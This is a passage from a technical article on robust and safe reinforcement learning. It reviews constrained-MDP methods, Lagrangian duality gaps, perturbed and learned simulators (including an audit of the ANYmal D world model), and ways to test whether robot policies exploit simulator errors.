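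Most methods limit the average total cost of a run because it has the same mathematical form as the return. Discounting reduces the weight of late violations, so with γ = 0.99, a violation 500 steps into a run counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. Without discounting, a limit on the average cost can also limit the probability of violation. If every violating step has a cost of 1, the average cost is at least as large as the probability that a run contains a violation, so a limit of 0.01 keeps that probability at or below 1%. Benchmarks often use much looser limits.

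### The robust constrained problem

Write J(π, P) for the return of policy π under transition rule P, C(π, P) for its expected total cost, and 𝒫 for the perturbation set. The robust constrained problem is

maximise min_{P ∈ 𝒫} J(π, P), subject to max_{P ∈ 𝒫} C(π, P) ≤ d.

The simulator variant that lowers return the most may not be the one that raises cost the most. For example, a weak motor may lower the vehicle's return the most, while a slippery floor causes the longest overrun. If only the cost limit has to hold under shifted conditions, the engineer can maximise the nominal return and keep the worst-case constraint.

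The usual way to solve constrained problems is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price λ on each unit of excess cost. Training alternates between improving the policy on

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

and adjusting the price by

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while it has room to spare. The robust version replaces J and C with their worst-case values.

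Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, tested this approach on six simulated tasks with a cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. They trained with three values of one parameter, including the nominal one, and tested with nine or ten others. For example, they trained with pole masses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and tested with masses from 0.05 to 0.8. The overshoot in the table is how far the average cost per step exceeded its limit.

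| Training objective | Return in tests | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal return, nominal constraint | 673 | 0.18 |
| Worst-case return, nominal constraint | 708 | 0.17 |
| Nominal return, worst-case constraint | 684 | 0.11 |
| Worst-case return, worst-case constraint | 734 | 0.10 |

Making only the return robust raised the return by 5% and left the overshoot almost unchanged. With a second base algorithm, the same change raised the return by 15%, and the overshoot stayed at 0.19. The worst-case constraint nearly halved the overshoot, apparently without lowering the return, although returns varied widely between runs.

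The policies still exceeded their limits by a lot. Five of the six tasks had limits of 0.1 or 0.115, so an overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the limit. Some tests went far beyond the training range, such as walker torsos of 0.42 to 0.57 after training on 0.30 to 0.34. The method also runs the policy only in the nominal simulator and uses the other variants to compute one next state at a time, so it never follows a perturbed run to the states where violations may occur. On one walker task, the robust policies instead kept their cost far below the limit, which Mankowitz and colleagues describe as possibly too conservative.

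Theoretical work followed over the next few years. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021) illustrates the problem with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a large fine for a traffic violation or a collision. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) gave a robust Lagrangian method with guarantees that it converges and that the policy meets its constraints across the whole uncertainty set. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) added guarantees on worst-case return and constraint violation at every training step.

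### Compliance with and without perturbations

Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared several kinds of perturbation on five simulated tasks. Their method, RAMU, needs only one training simulator. It scales every component of each recorded state change by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. It does this five times, predicts the future cost from each result, and takes a weighted average of the predictions, with about 46% of the weight on the highest cost and about 6% on the lowest. RAMU averages predicted returns in the same way, with the most weight on the lowest return.

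The table gives return and cost in perturbed test simulators, relative to training without perturbations. All methods had the same constraint on average cost.

| Training | Tests within the cost limit | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, different parameter from the test | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Domain randomisation, same parameter as the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
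| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversary that sometimes replaces the action | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Domain randomisation had the highest return. RAMU's return was about 5% lower and the adversarial method's about 8% lower, but both complied better, cutting the constraint cost by roughly a further third. Randomising the wrong parameter hardly helped. The version of domain randomisation that did help trained on some of the test conditions, an advantage that RAMU didn't have.

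Staying within the limit is a weak standard here. Each violating step adds 1 to the run's total, and the limit is 100 in a run of 1,000 steps, so a policy can violate the safety rule on 10% of steps and still count as compliant.

### Why a price on violations can fail

In an ordinary constrained problem, the Lagrangian method relies on strong duality, which means that at the right multiplier λ, the highest Lagrangian score equals the return of the best policy that satisfies the constraints. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which strong duality fails for the robust problem.

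The system has two states. The home state gives 1 unit of reward per step, and the service state gives 1 unit of a second quantity, service, which must reach a required level. At home, the policy can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave fails with probability p, which is between 0.25 and 0.75. The system always returns home from the service state. The discount factor is 0.5.

Let R be the discounted reward and S the discounted service. If p is known, all policies lie on the line R = 2 − S, so every unit of service costs one unit of reward. If p is uncertain, the worst case for service is p = 0.75, because attempts to leave usually fail. The worst case for reward is p = 0.25, because they usually succeed. Combining the worst-case values gives

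R = 3/(1 + S) − 1,

which is a curve that sags below the straight line between its endpoints.

Suppose the required service is 0.1. The best compliant policy tries to leave 42% of the time and has a worst-case reward of 1.727. No value of λ, the multiplier on the service constraint, makes this policy score highest. At λ = 2.45, never leaving and always trying to leave both score 1.755, while the best compliant policy scores 1.727. Below that value, never leaving scores highest and provides no service, and above it, always trying to leave scores highest and provides 0.22, more than twice the requirement. Updating λ can therefore push the policy back and forth between these two extremes.

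The paper calculates the gap for a required service of 1, which no policy in the example can reach. The formulas also give a small gap, about 1.6% of the reward, for a required service of 0.1. Drawing one of the two extreme policies at random before each run would close this gap, with a worst-case reward of 1.755 and an average service of 0.1. But 55% of the runs would then use a policy that provides no service, which is a poor solution if service stands for safety. Ma and colleagues (2025) also note that a gap doesn't prove that a Lagrangian method will fail in a given case.

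### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) is an alternative that doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier. It builds on CRPO, a 2021 method that checks the constraints before each update. If the policy violates a constraint, CRPO updates it to reduce that violation, and otherwise updates it to raise the return. Near the constraint limit, CRPO can alternate between these two kinds of update and fail to keep the best compliant policy it has found.

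RRPO uses worst-case values for the return and every constraint, and stores the best policy that meets all constraints within a tolerance. That policy's return also becomes a threshold. If a later policy meets the constraints but its return falls too far below the threshold, RRPO optimizes the return again. At the end, it outputs the stored policy.

The guarantee weakens as the perturbation set grows. Let c be the largest total variation distance between two transition rules in the set. However long training runs, both the possible loss of return and the tolerance on the constraints include a term

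4ℓc/(1 − γ)²,

where ℓ describes how strongly the visited states depend on the transition rule. With γ = 0.99 and ℓ = 1, this term reaches 100 at c = 0.0025. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100 either, so the guarantee then says nothing. An earlier version of the paper left the term out, and the team corrected it after comments from other researchers.

All three main experiments are simulations, with three training runs per method:

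- In a grid world, the test made every move slip with probability 0.2, while the training simulator had no slipping. RRPO learned a long, safe path, and ordinary CRPO learned the shortest path, which risks breaking the limit when moves slip.
- In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, the test raised gravity by 20%, from 0.0025 to 0.003. RRPO had much lower violation costs than CRPO.
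- On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with an energy limit, a robust method without the constraint scored highest but broke the limit. RRPO had a higher return than a robust Lagrangian method while staying within it.

The paper shows these results as curves and gives no table of violation rates or lost return. In Mountain Car, the team chose the radius of the uncertainty set by hand from five values between 0.00001 and 0.001. Larger radii made the policy too conservative, and smaller ones made it behave like a policy without robust training. The radius of 0.0002 therefore isn't an estimate of the simulator's error in gravity.

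### Limiting the peak cost

Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sum of costs with a value that tracks the highest cost ahead:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · c(s) + γ · max{ c(s), E[V(s′)] }.

In a deterministic system with γ close to 1, V is close to the highest cost in the rest of the run. In a random system, the expectation inside the formula averages over possible futures, so V can be low even when some of them reach a high cost.

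Their example has this problem. One action gives a reward of 4 at zero cost and ends the run. The other gives a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5 and lets the run continue. With a limit of 0.4 on V and γ = 0.9, the best permitted policy ends the run 20% of the time at each step. Its V is exactly 0.4, but 80% of its runs include a cost of 0.5, which is above the limit. An engineer who needs a true peak limit should therefore also measure the highest cost in each test run.

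The example also shows that strong duality can fail for this constraint even without model uncertainty. The best permitted policy has a return of 25.7, while the Lagrangian bound is 64.8.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore minimise a single worst-case score,

max{ L/β, V − b },

where L is the total loss (the negative of the return, scaled so that each step's loss is between 0 and 1), b is the limit and β is a large number. When the policy exceeds the limit by more than L/β, training works on the constraint, and otherwise it works on the loss. With γ = 0.99, L is at most 100, so β = 1,000 keeps the first term at or below 0.1. Any policy that meets the limit then scores at most 0.1, so the policy with the lowest score can exceed the limit by at most 0.1. At β = 25, the value the team used for a cart-pole, the same calculation allows an excess of 4, which is twice the limit in that task.

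To account for model error, the method adds a penalty to its predictions of loss and cost. The experiments also perturb gravity during training with normally distributed noise. This noise is unbounded, so the perturbation set in the experiments doesn't match the one in the theory.

On the cart-pole, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 in training and 2.0 in the test. The full method had a peak cost of zero and the highest return, while a Lagrangian policy trained without noise broke the limit. But a policy trained on the new score without noise also stayed within the limit, so training with noise was not necessary to comply in this test. The limit was also lenient, because the cart was meant to stay within 1 unit of the centre but the cost limit of 2 would have let it go almost 2 units away.

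On HalfCheetah, the noise was smaller in the test (1.5) than in training (2.0). The cost was the amount by which the largest motor command exceeded 0.5, with a limit of 0.1. The full method had the highest test return and kept its peak cost below the limit, although its return during training was lower than that of two methods trained without noise. Clipping every command at 0.6 would guarantee compliance at any gravity, so this test gives little evidence about limits on distance or speed, which depend on how the robot moves. Both experiments are simulations, and the paper reports the comparisons in graphs without violation rates.

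### Tests on real robots

*SPiDR* provides evidence from hardware. *SPiDR* starts from a bound on the real cost, which is at most the average simulated cost plus a term that grows with the distance between the simulated and real dynamics. That distance is unknown during training, so the method uses the disagreement between simulators as a substitute. At each step it asks n simulator variants for the next state and trains with the cost

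c̃ = c + w · v,

where v is the variance of the n predictions, summed over the components of the state, and w is a weight. On the braking vehicle, the variants would disagree most during hard braking, so the policy would have a reason to brake earlier and more gently.

The team trained policies in simulation for a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, then tested each car policy in five real-world trials and each Go1 policy in ten. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation and a limit on the average cost over all variants met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots. Policies trained with the penalty met the limit on both. On the Go1, the return fell by about as much as it did with domain randomisation. On the car, the penalty improved performance because the domain-randomised policies often overshot the target.

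RAMU did well in Queeney and Benosman's simulations, but a Go1 running a RAMU policy followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the others. These trials used RAMU's default settings, so tuning might have helped.

In simulated tests on three walking and running tasks, policies kept their constraints when trained with eight or more variants, and using up to 32 added little training time. The formal guarantee also requires the weighted disagreement to be at least as large as the effect of the real model error, which nobody can check without data from the real system. If every variant omits the same effect, the penalty can be too small. In a simulated race-car test, the training simulator left out effects present in the test, and SPiDR was still the only method to meet the limit.

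## Perturbing simulators that are learned from data

A learned simulator is a neural network fitted to recordings of a system. It predicts the next state from recent states and actions. The basic network in Singh's audit has 1.4 million weights, and none of them represents friction or mass. The engineer therefore has to perturb the network itself or its predictions.

### How the errors behave

A learned simulator's errors depend on which states the policy visits. The network is usually accurate near the recorded states, but elsewhere it extrapolates, and its predictions need not obey physics. Training can take the policy far from the recorded states.

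Errors also accumulate, because each prediction becomes the next input. Singh compared networks fitted to predict one step ahead with networks fitted to predict eight steps in a row from their own output. The one-step networks had a 14% smaller error after one step, but their error was 2.6 times as large as the eight-step networks' after 100 steps, or 2 seconds of walking, and 5.4 times as large after 368 steps.

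In the one-step networks, a small disturbance, such as the network's own prediction error, grew at a rate of 0.61 per second, which multiplies it by e^(0.61 × 2) ≈ 3.4 over 2 seconds. In the eight-step networks, it shrank at 0.43 per second, to about 42% of its original size after 2 seconds. Perturbations added during policy training would also fade in the eight-step networks, so brief random noise may not represent a persistent modelling error well.

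### Variants from ensembles and dropout

One way to get simulator variants is to train an ensemble of networks on the same recordings, each from different starting weights, and use one network per episode. Their predictions tend to be similar where recordings are plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so the perturbation grows automatically as the policy moves away from the recorded data. The drawback is that training time grows with the number of networks.

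Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, get many variants of a simulator from a single network by using dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. They keep dropout on while the policy trains, although engineers normally use it only while fitting a network. They draw a new selection at every step, and each selection gives slightly different dynamics.

A car-racing video game stood in for reality in tests of the method. The recordings came from a skilled policy that took random actions 10% of the time. Every policy in the table trained only in a learned simulator.

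| Simulator during policy training | Return in the real game |
|---|---|
| One network, no perturbation | 388 |
| Two networks, one drawn per episode | 402 |
| Two networks, redrawn at every step | −77 |
| Small noise on the predicted state | 442 |
| Large noise on the predicted state | 180 |
| Dropout only while fitting the network | −36 |
| Dropout while fitting and during policy training | 610 |

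A random policy scored −53, and a policy trained directly in the game scored 885. The dropout network was less accurate than the ordinary one on held-out recordings, so the improvement must have come from the variation. Switching networks at every step failed because the policy also takes the network's internal memory as input, and each network stores information there differently.

The perturbation budget is the share of units that dropout switches off. Wellmer and Kwok used 5% while fitting the network and 10% during policy training. Returns in the real games improved as the policy-training rate rose, up to somewhere between 10% and 20%, even though the network's predictions got steadily worse. Wellmer and Kwok suggest that beyond this point the simulator no longer represents the same task. The network also has to be fitted with dropout to work with missing units. When they applied dropout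 to a network fitted without it, the policy scored −43 in a slightly simplified version of the racing game.

In a second game, where the player dodges fireballs, selecting anew at every step gave a return of 933, compared with 786 when selecting once per episode. This seems to contradict the earlier point that per-step perturbations average out. A possible explanation is that the network's memory carries the effect of each selection into later steps.

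Each result comes from the best policy that a method produced, so it's unclear how much the scores would vary between training runs. The improvement in the fireball game was also modest, from 849 to 933. An earlier method, which makes a single simulator's predictions more random, had a higher published score in that game, although Wellmer and Kwok couldn't reproduce that score.

### Sim2Act

Noise can also vary with the network's estimate of its uncertainty. In *Sim2Act*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for supply chains, where a simulator learned from order records predicts delivery delays and rewards. They point out that a policy chooses by comparing actions, so a small error in one action's predicted reward can change which action looks best. If the true rewards of two actions are 10 and 9.8, underestimating the higher one by 3% reverses their order.

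The method first tries to correct such errors. A second model, the calibrator, gives each state s and action a the weight

b(s, a) = exp(s · w_a) / Σₖ exp(s · wₖ),

where each action k has its own list of adjustable numbers wₖ. The simulator adjusts its predictions to minimise the weighted error E[b(s, a) · error(s, a)], while the calibrator adjusts its weights to maximise it. The calibrator therefore puts the most weight on the actions with the largest errors, and the simulator has to reduce those errors first.

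The policy then trains on perturbed states. For each state, the simulator outputs a mean and a covariance matrix for its compressed internal description of the situation. The method draws M descriptions from that normal distribution and converts them back into states. The policy picks an action in each one, and the simulator predicts the rewards r₁ to r_M. Each action gets the score

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

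where r̄ is the group's average reward. With predicted rewards of 6, 7, 9 and 10, the scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2, so training makes the last two actions more likely and the others less likely. A second term pushes up the predicted reward in the unperturbed state. Because the method works with averages, it is closer to domain randomisation than to worst-case training.

Cao and colleagues tested Sim2Act on three sets of order records and compared it with Sim2Dec, the method it extends. The score adds normalised profit to the on-time rate, for a maximum of 2. On the largest dataset, Sim2Act scored 1.123 without perturbations and 1.122 with them, while Sim2Dec fell from 1.103 to 1.034. Over the worst 5% of perturbed runs, Sim2Act averaged 0.61 and Sim2Dec averaged 0.53.

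The calibration had a smaller visible effect. Overall prediction accuracy on that dataset was 93.52% with calibration and 93.51% for Sim2Dec, and accuracy on the most common action rose from 91.50% to 91.55%, but calibration reduced the loss of profit under perturbation from 6.9% to 4.8%. The calibrator's objective measures only the size of an error, so a large error that leaves the best action unchanged gets more weight than a small one that reverses the order of the actions.

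None of these tests ran on a live supply chain. Order records show only the result of the action someone took, so scoring a different action requires a prediction. The results show that Sim2Act's policies are stable under noise, which is weaker than showing that they don't exploit the simulator, because an exploit that works in every perturbed state would also look stable.

### Penalising uncertain regions

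The usual alternative to perturbation is to keep the policy away from states where the simulator's predictions are uncertain. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes two influential methods from 2020. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward in proportion to the disagreement within an ensemble of models, and MOReL ends a simulated run when the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. SPiDR's cost penalty, described earlier, applies a similar idea to safety limits.

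Penalties and perturbations can favour different behaviour. In this invented example, five networks predict the return of four behaviours, and the penalty is ten times the networks' disagreement about the next state.

| Behaviour | Predicted returns | Average | Disagreement | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar gait | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 9 |
| New gait | 13, 12, 12, 12, 11 | 12 | 0.6 | 6 |
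| Exploit in two networks | 15, 15, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 0.8 | −2 |
| Exploit in all networks | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 0.1 | 14 |

Both methods reject the exploit that works in only two networks, but neither removes the exploit that all five share. Average-return training selects the new gait because it does well in every network, even though the networks predict different details of the motion. The penalty favors the familiar gait, which is safer if the real robot might behave unlike any of the five networks but gives up 2 points if the new gait works on the real robot.

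A penalty also works only if the disagreement is the right size. Singh measured this for the Robotic World Model, a simulator that Li, Krause and Hutter published in 2025 for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. A follow-up version penalises disagreement among five output heads, which make separate predictions from one shared network.

At 100 steps, the disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of the real outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. Covering 68% would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 one step ahead, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368 steps. Raising the penalty's weight can correct a constant factor, but a weight that is right for the first step is nearly five times too small by the hundredth. Calibration may be worse on new recordings, because the published model may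 have been trained on the ones used here.

The spread is small partly because the heads share 89% of their parameters. Five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps. The published code also feeds the average prediction back to all five heads, which keeps their predictions close together. When each head continued from its own predictions instead, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%.

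### The ANYmal D audit

In November 2026, Singh published an audit of the Robotic World Model, from its data to the policies trained in it. The public recording covers only 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground, in ten episodes, with about twenty speed and turning commands. The robot never falls in the recording. Singh rebuilt the simulator from this data, trained policies in it, and tested them in a separate physics model of the robot. The original team's policy fell in just 1 of 80 episodes in the physics model, so that model is a reasonable test.

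In a pilot, policies trained in three rebuilt simulators earned simulated returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, while a policy trained in the published simulator earned 2.07. But the policy from the published simulator did better in the physics model, where it fell in 10% of episodes and the other three fell in all 80.

The lack of falls in the training data explains much of this. A separate network in the simulator predicts when an episode ends in a fall, and it had no examples to learn from. As a result, at most 0.2% of the failing policies' 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, and the policies could not learn in training that their movements would topple the robot. Even when Singh gave the rebuilt simulators the true history just before a real fall, they predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases.

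The failing policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of the original team's policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the published simulator. Only 12.8% of the speed and turning commands used in policy training were close to any in the recorded data.

Each of those three simulators used a single network and no uncertainty penalty. Singh then rebuilt the version with five heads and the penalty, and trained two policies in it. One stood still, and the other fell in every physics episode. This simulator was wrong in the opposite way, predicting a fall in every simulated episode by about step 17.

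More data didn't solve the problem either. Singh generated 6 million transitions in the physics model, including noisy and random motion, and fitted new five-head simulators to them. In one of these simulators, the policy gradually learned to end episodes sooner, until their length had shrunk from 228 steps to 1, because the penalty had become larger than the reward for walking. For example, if each step brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.5, walking for 100 steps scores −50, while falling on the first step scores −0.5.

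The original team reports that the penalty let policies trained purely from recordings work on a real robot, so it can help when the simulator is better. Singh also found two mistakes in how the new simulators were trained. The training gave too little weight to errors in quantities such as body tilt, and it lasted for only a small fraction of one pass through the data.

### Better predictions, worse policies

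To avoid these mistakes, Singh started from the published simulator and trained it further on data from the physics model, in small increments. All 18 resulting copies predicted the physics more accurately than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. At the original learning rate, 20 updates were enough to ruin the simulator for policy training. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all produced policies that failed, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error.

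The prediction horizon may be part of the explanation, since only two of the 18 copies were more accurate than the original at 100 steps. But it can't be the full explanation, because one of the simulators built from the 6 million transitions was more accurate than the published one at 1, 8 and 100 steps. When the original team's policy ran inside that simulator, the robot fell in 39% of simulated episodes, compared with none in the published simulator. The policy isn't exploiting this error, which makes it perform worse, but a policy can hardly learn to walk in a simulator where good walking often fails.

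Prediction tests also replay recorded commands, so they show little about the states a policy reaches during training. The five heads also disagreed more in most of the retrained copies, which increases the penalty for walking. Singh considers this a possible cause but hasn't tested it, and says the actual reason is unknown.

The audit has one author and covers one robot with one gait, without hardware tests. Its main statistical tests were inconclusive about whether any measure of error predicts how well the policies walk. Training was short, and even the policies from the published simulator fell in roughly a third of episodes in the later tests. The exploitation in the pilot is clear, but the audit's explanation of why accuracy and walking performance diverged is much less certain.

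### What the perturbation set has to add

Perturbing simulators fitted to the ANYmal D recording is unlikely to produce the missing falls, however wide the set of perturbations. The best remedy is to record falls, for example in a physics engine or with a robot on a harness, and fit the simulator to them. A hand-written rule could also end the episode when the body tilts too far, but only if the network predicts the tilt correctly.

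An engineer should compare an ensemble's spread with measured errors before using the spread to set the perturbation budget. Singh fitted a separate multiplier for the spread at each prediction horizon, using nine episodes, and tested the multipliers on the tenth. This brought the one-standard-deviation coverage close to the correct 68%, but at 100 steps two standard deviations covered only 84% of outcomes instead of 95%, so rare large errors would still fall outside the perturbation set. The multipliers also give no information about errors in states far from the recorded data, so the engineer has to keep the policy near that data or collect more.

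Every variant also has to remain a usable simulator, which is harder to ensure with network weights than with a friction coefficient. Rounding the published simulator's weights to 8 bits is a tiny change, but it tripled the error at 100 steps from 0.40 to 1.21, which is worse than the 0.80 error from repeating the last state. The same rounding did almost no harm to the rebuilt networks. An engineer who perturbs weights should therefore run each kind of variant for as many steps as policy training uses, and discard any that do worse than repeating the last state.

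### Repair by an adversarial policy

Instead of making the policy tolerate the simulator's errors, an engineer can look for the errors that a policy could exploit and correct them. Dann and colleagues choose the simulator that minimises

max_π | J_real(π) − J_sim(π) |,

the largest difference between real and simulated return for any policy. They show that this difference is at most

γ · L · E*.

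Here E* is the largest discounted sum of prediction errors that any policy can accumulate on the real system, and L limits how much the predicted return can change per unit of distance between states. If L is 2 points per metre and the worst policy accumulates 0.5 m of error, no policy's predicted return can be wrong by more than about 1 point.

The prediction error here is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. Unlike the total variation distance, it is always small when the predicted outcomes are close to the real ones.

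Because of the bound, ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the simulator's weaknesses, with prediction error as the reward. A second network, the critic, estimates where the simulator is wrong. A data-collecting policy learns to visit those states on the real system, the simulator trains on the new data, and the cycle repeats.

In tests on five simulated control tasks, the method reduced errors in sensitive regions, such as ground contact and joint limits, by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, but the error in sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. The comparison simulator was trained only on the initial recordings, which contained few of these situations, so part of the gain comes from the extra data.

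A second test measured the real return of policies trained entirely in the finished simulator, which matters more here. Dann and colleagues gave each method a million steps in the real environment to build its simulator. Policies from their simulator came close to the best possible return on all four tasks. The comparison method, which collected data with a reward-seeking policy and fitted the simulator in the usual way, produced policies that failed on three of the four. The methods differed in both data collection and fitting, so we can't tell from this test which one made the difference.

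The "real" environment in these tests was a physics engine. On a robot that takes 50 commands a second, a million steps would last about five and a half hours, and the data-collecting policy would spend that time seeking situations that the simulator predicts worst. For a walking robot, these probably include falls, which would provide useful training data for the simulator but could damage the robot.

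### Repair from people's preferences

Bhamidipaty and colleagues repair a simulator without new recordings. They propose showing people two simulated transitions and asking which is more realistic, because even people who couldn't control the robot can easily see that an object shouldn't pass through a wall. People must judge realism rather than task performance, since they might otherwise prefer a transition that takes a shortcut through the wall.

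For a transition σ, let ℓ(σ) be the logarithm of the probability that the simulator gives it. The method models the chance that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ as

P(σ₀ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀))).

Suppose the simulator assigns a probability of 0.9 to passing through the wall and 0.1 to stopping at it. The formula then gives only a 10% chance that a person will prefer stopping. If the person prefers stopping, training raises its probability and lowers the probability of passing through. Because each answer contains little information, RENEW collects answers mostly about states where an ensemble's predictions differ.

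With 1,600 answers, this raised the share of correct transitions in a 10 × 10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions started from randomly chosen states. In a 20 × 20 maze, the share rose from 87.9% to 94.9%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, targeted questions improved the simulator, while random ones made it worse. Preferences are still an inefficient way to build a simulator from scratch, since it took about a million answers to match 1,000 recorded transitions.

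In these tests, a program that knew the correct next state gave every answer, but real people would make mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction accuracy and uncertainty, not whether policies stopped exploiting the simulator. In the 20 × 20 maze, about 5% of transitions were still wrong, and a single remaining gap in a wall may be enough for a policy to exploit.

Targeting by disagreement has the same weakness as the penalty, because it misses errors that every network shares. If both transitions in a question come from a simulator that almost never predicts a fall, people will rarely see a fall they could choose. The ANYmal D simulators would need recorded or hand-made examples of falls before preferences could correct them.

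## Testing whether the exploit is gone

A policy that scores well in the simulators it trained on may still be exploiting them, so the engineer has to test it under conditions not used in training. These tests show whether the perturbations removed the exploit, though more training on the nominal simulator can bring it back.

### Matched policies

The engineer trains one group of policies on the nominal simulator and another with perturbations. Both groups use the same network, reward, learning algorithm and number of simulator steps, including any steps an adversary uses. Policies often learn more slowly with perturbations, so both groups should get enough steps for the slower one to finish learning.

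Each group needs several training runs from different random starts, because one good policy is weak evidence that the training method is reliable. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives confidence intervals for sets of ten independent training trials. Even if all ten succeed, the 95% interval for the method's success rate runs from 72% to 100%.

Training curves can't replace these tests. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a cart-pole controller trained without randomisation had a lower training loss but never swung the pole close to upright on the physical system.

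The engineer should choose the test variants and the pass mark before seeing any results, and first check that a policy that does nothing would fail. Singh fixed the outcome measure for the ANYmal D policies in advance, but it turned out to reward standing still. Policies trained in the two most heavily damaged simulators never fell because they never walked, so those simulators ranked third and fourth out of nine.

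### Sweeps, combinations and unfamiliar errors

A sweep changes one parameter in small steps and records the return at each setting. For the friction exploit that earns 15 within 2% of nominal, a sweep from −10% to +10% in 1% steps gives 15 at the five middle settings and 0 at the other sixteen. A policy without the exploit gives 10 at all 21 settings. With 10% steps, the engineer would see only 0, 15 and 0, and couldn't tell whether the peak extended 2% or 9% on each side of nominal.

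A sharp peak at the nominal value suggests a narrow exploit but doesn't prove one. A legitimate policy that slides a puck to a distant target with a single push also works only near the friction it was trained on. To tell the two apart, the engineer has to look at what the policy does at the peak and compare the peak's width with the likely error in the parameter.

Muratore and colleagues ran such sweeps for a ball-balancing plate and a cart-pole, with 360 simulated runs per setting. Policies trained with nominal parameters were less robust to changes in ball mass, friction or action delay than policies trained with randomised parameters. Changing the radius of the motor's pinion had little effect on any policy, so in these tests that parameter was an unlikely source of a narrow exploit.

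Varying one parameter at a time would miss the earlier exploit that fails only when very low friction and very long delay occur together. Sampling both parameters at random would take about 300 tries for a 95% chance of testing that combination at least once, so it is quicker to test the extreme combinations directly. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its tests near the failure boundary, where a policy succeeds half the time. This maps the boundary efficiently, but the share of these tests that fail is not the policy's failure rate in use.

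The sweeps should continue past the training bounds to show how quickly performance declines. If it drops suddenly just outside them, the policy has no margin if the bounds are slightly wrong, whereas a gradual decline leaves some. The engineer should also reserve at least one kind of simulator error, such as soft ground or a slow sensor, for testing only.

In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built three target simulators of this kind for a Unitree G1 humanoid. In each one they changed the same five joint and motor properties, making every change larger from one target to the next.

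| Change from the nominal simulator | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added joint damping (simulator units) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Added joint friction (simulator units) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Action delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
| Error in measured joint angle | 0.003 rad | 0.006 rad | 0.009 rad |
| Motor inertia at the joint | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 2.5 |

According to the listed training settings, the baseline running policies were trained with joint-angle errors of up to 0.015 rad, but not with the other four changes. Their performance fell sharply as the changes grew. In one test on the hard target, the baseline's episodes lasted on average 32.6% of their full length, compared with 100% in its training simulator.

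Because the values are fixed, every policy faces the same test, and the three levels show roughly where performance breaks down. But all five properties change together, so the engineer can't tell which one caused a failure. Restoring the properties to their nominal values one at a time would identify the cause. The comparison with Fey and colleagues' method is also uneven, since that method learned a motor correction from five minutes of target-simulator data.

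### A second simulator, then the real system

Variants of one physics engine share its contact model and omit the same physical effects, so an exploit can work in all of them. A second simulator with different contact equations can expose such an exploit. But a policy known to work on the real system must first work in the second simulator too. If it doesn't, a new policy's failure there is little evidence of an exploit.

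Singh also used this check on learned simulators by running the original team's policy in the published simulator and 18 retrained copies. The policy's tracking score in each simulator had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked. All 19 simulators came from the same original, so the check may work less well on unrelated ones.

Trials on the real system can start at low speed, in conditions where both simulators predict success, and then gradually extend to higher speeds and other conditions. The engineer scores the trials with the reward function used in training.

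The real trials also test the simulated tests. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) measures how sensitive a policy is to perturbation d by

I_d = (S_max − S_d) / (S_max − S_min),

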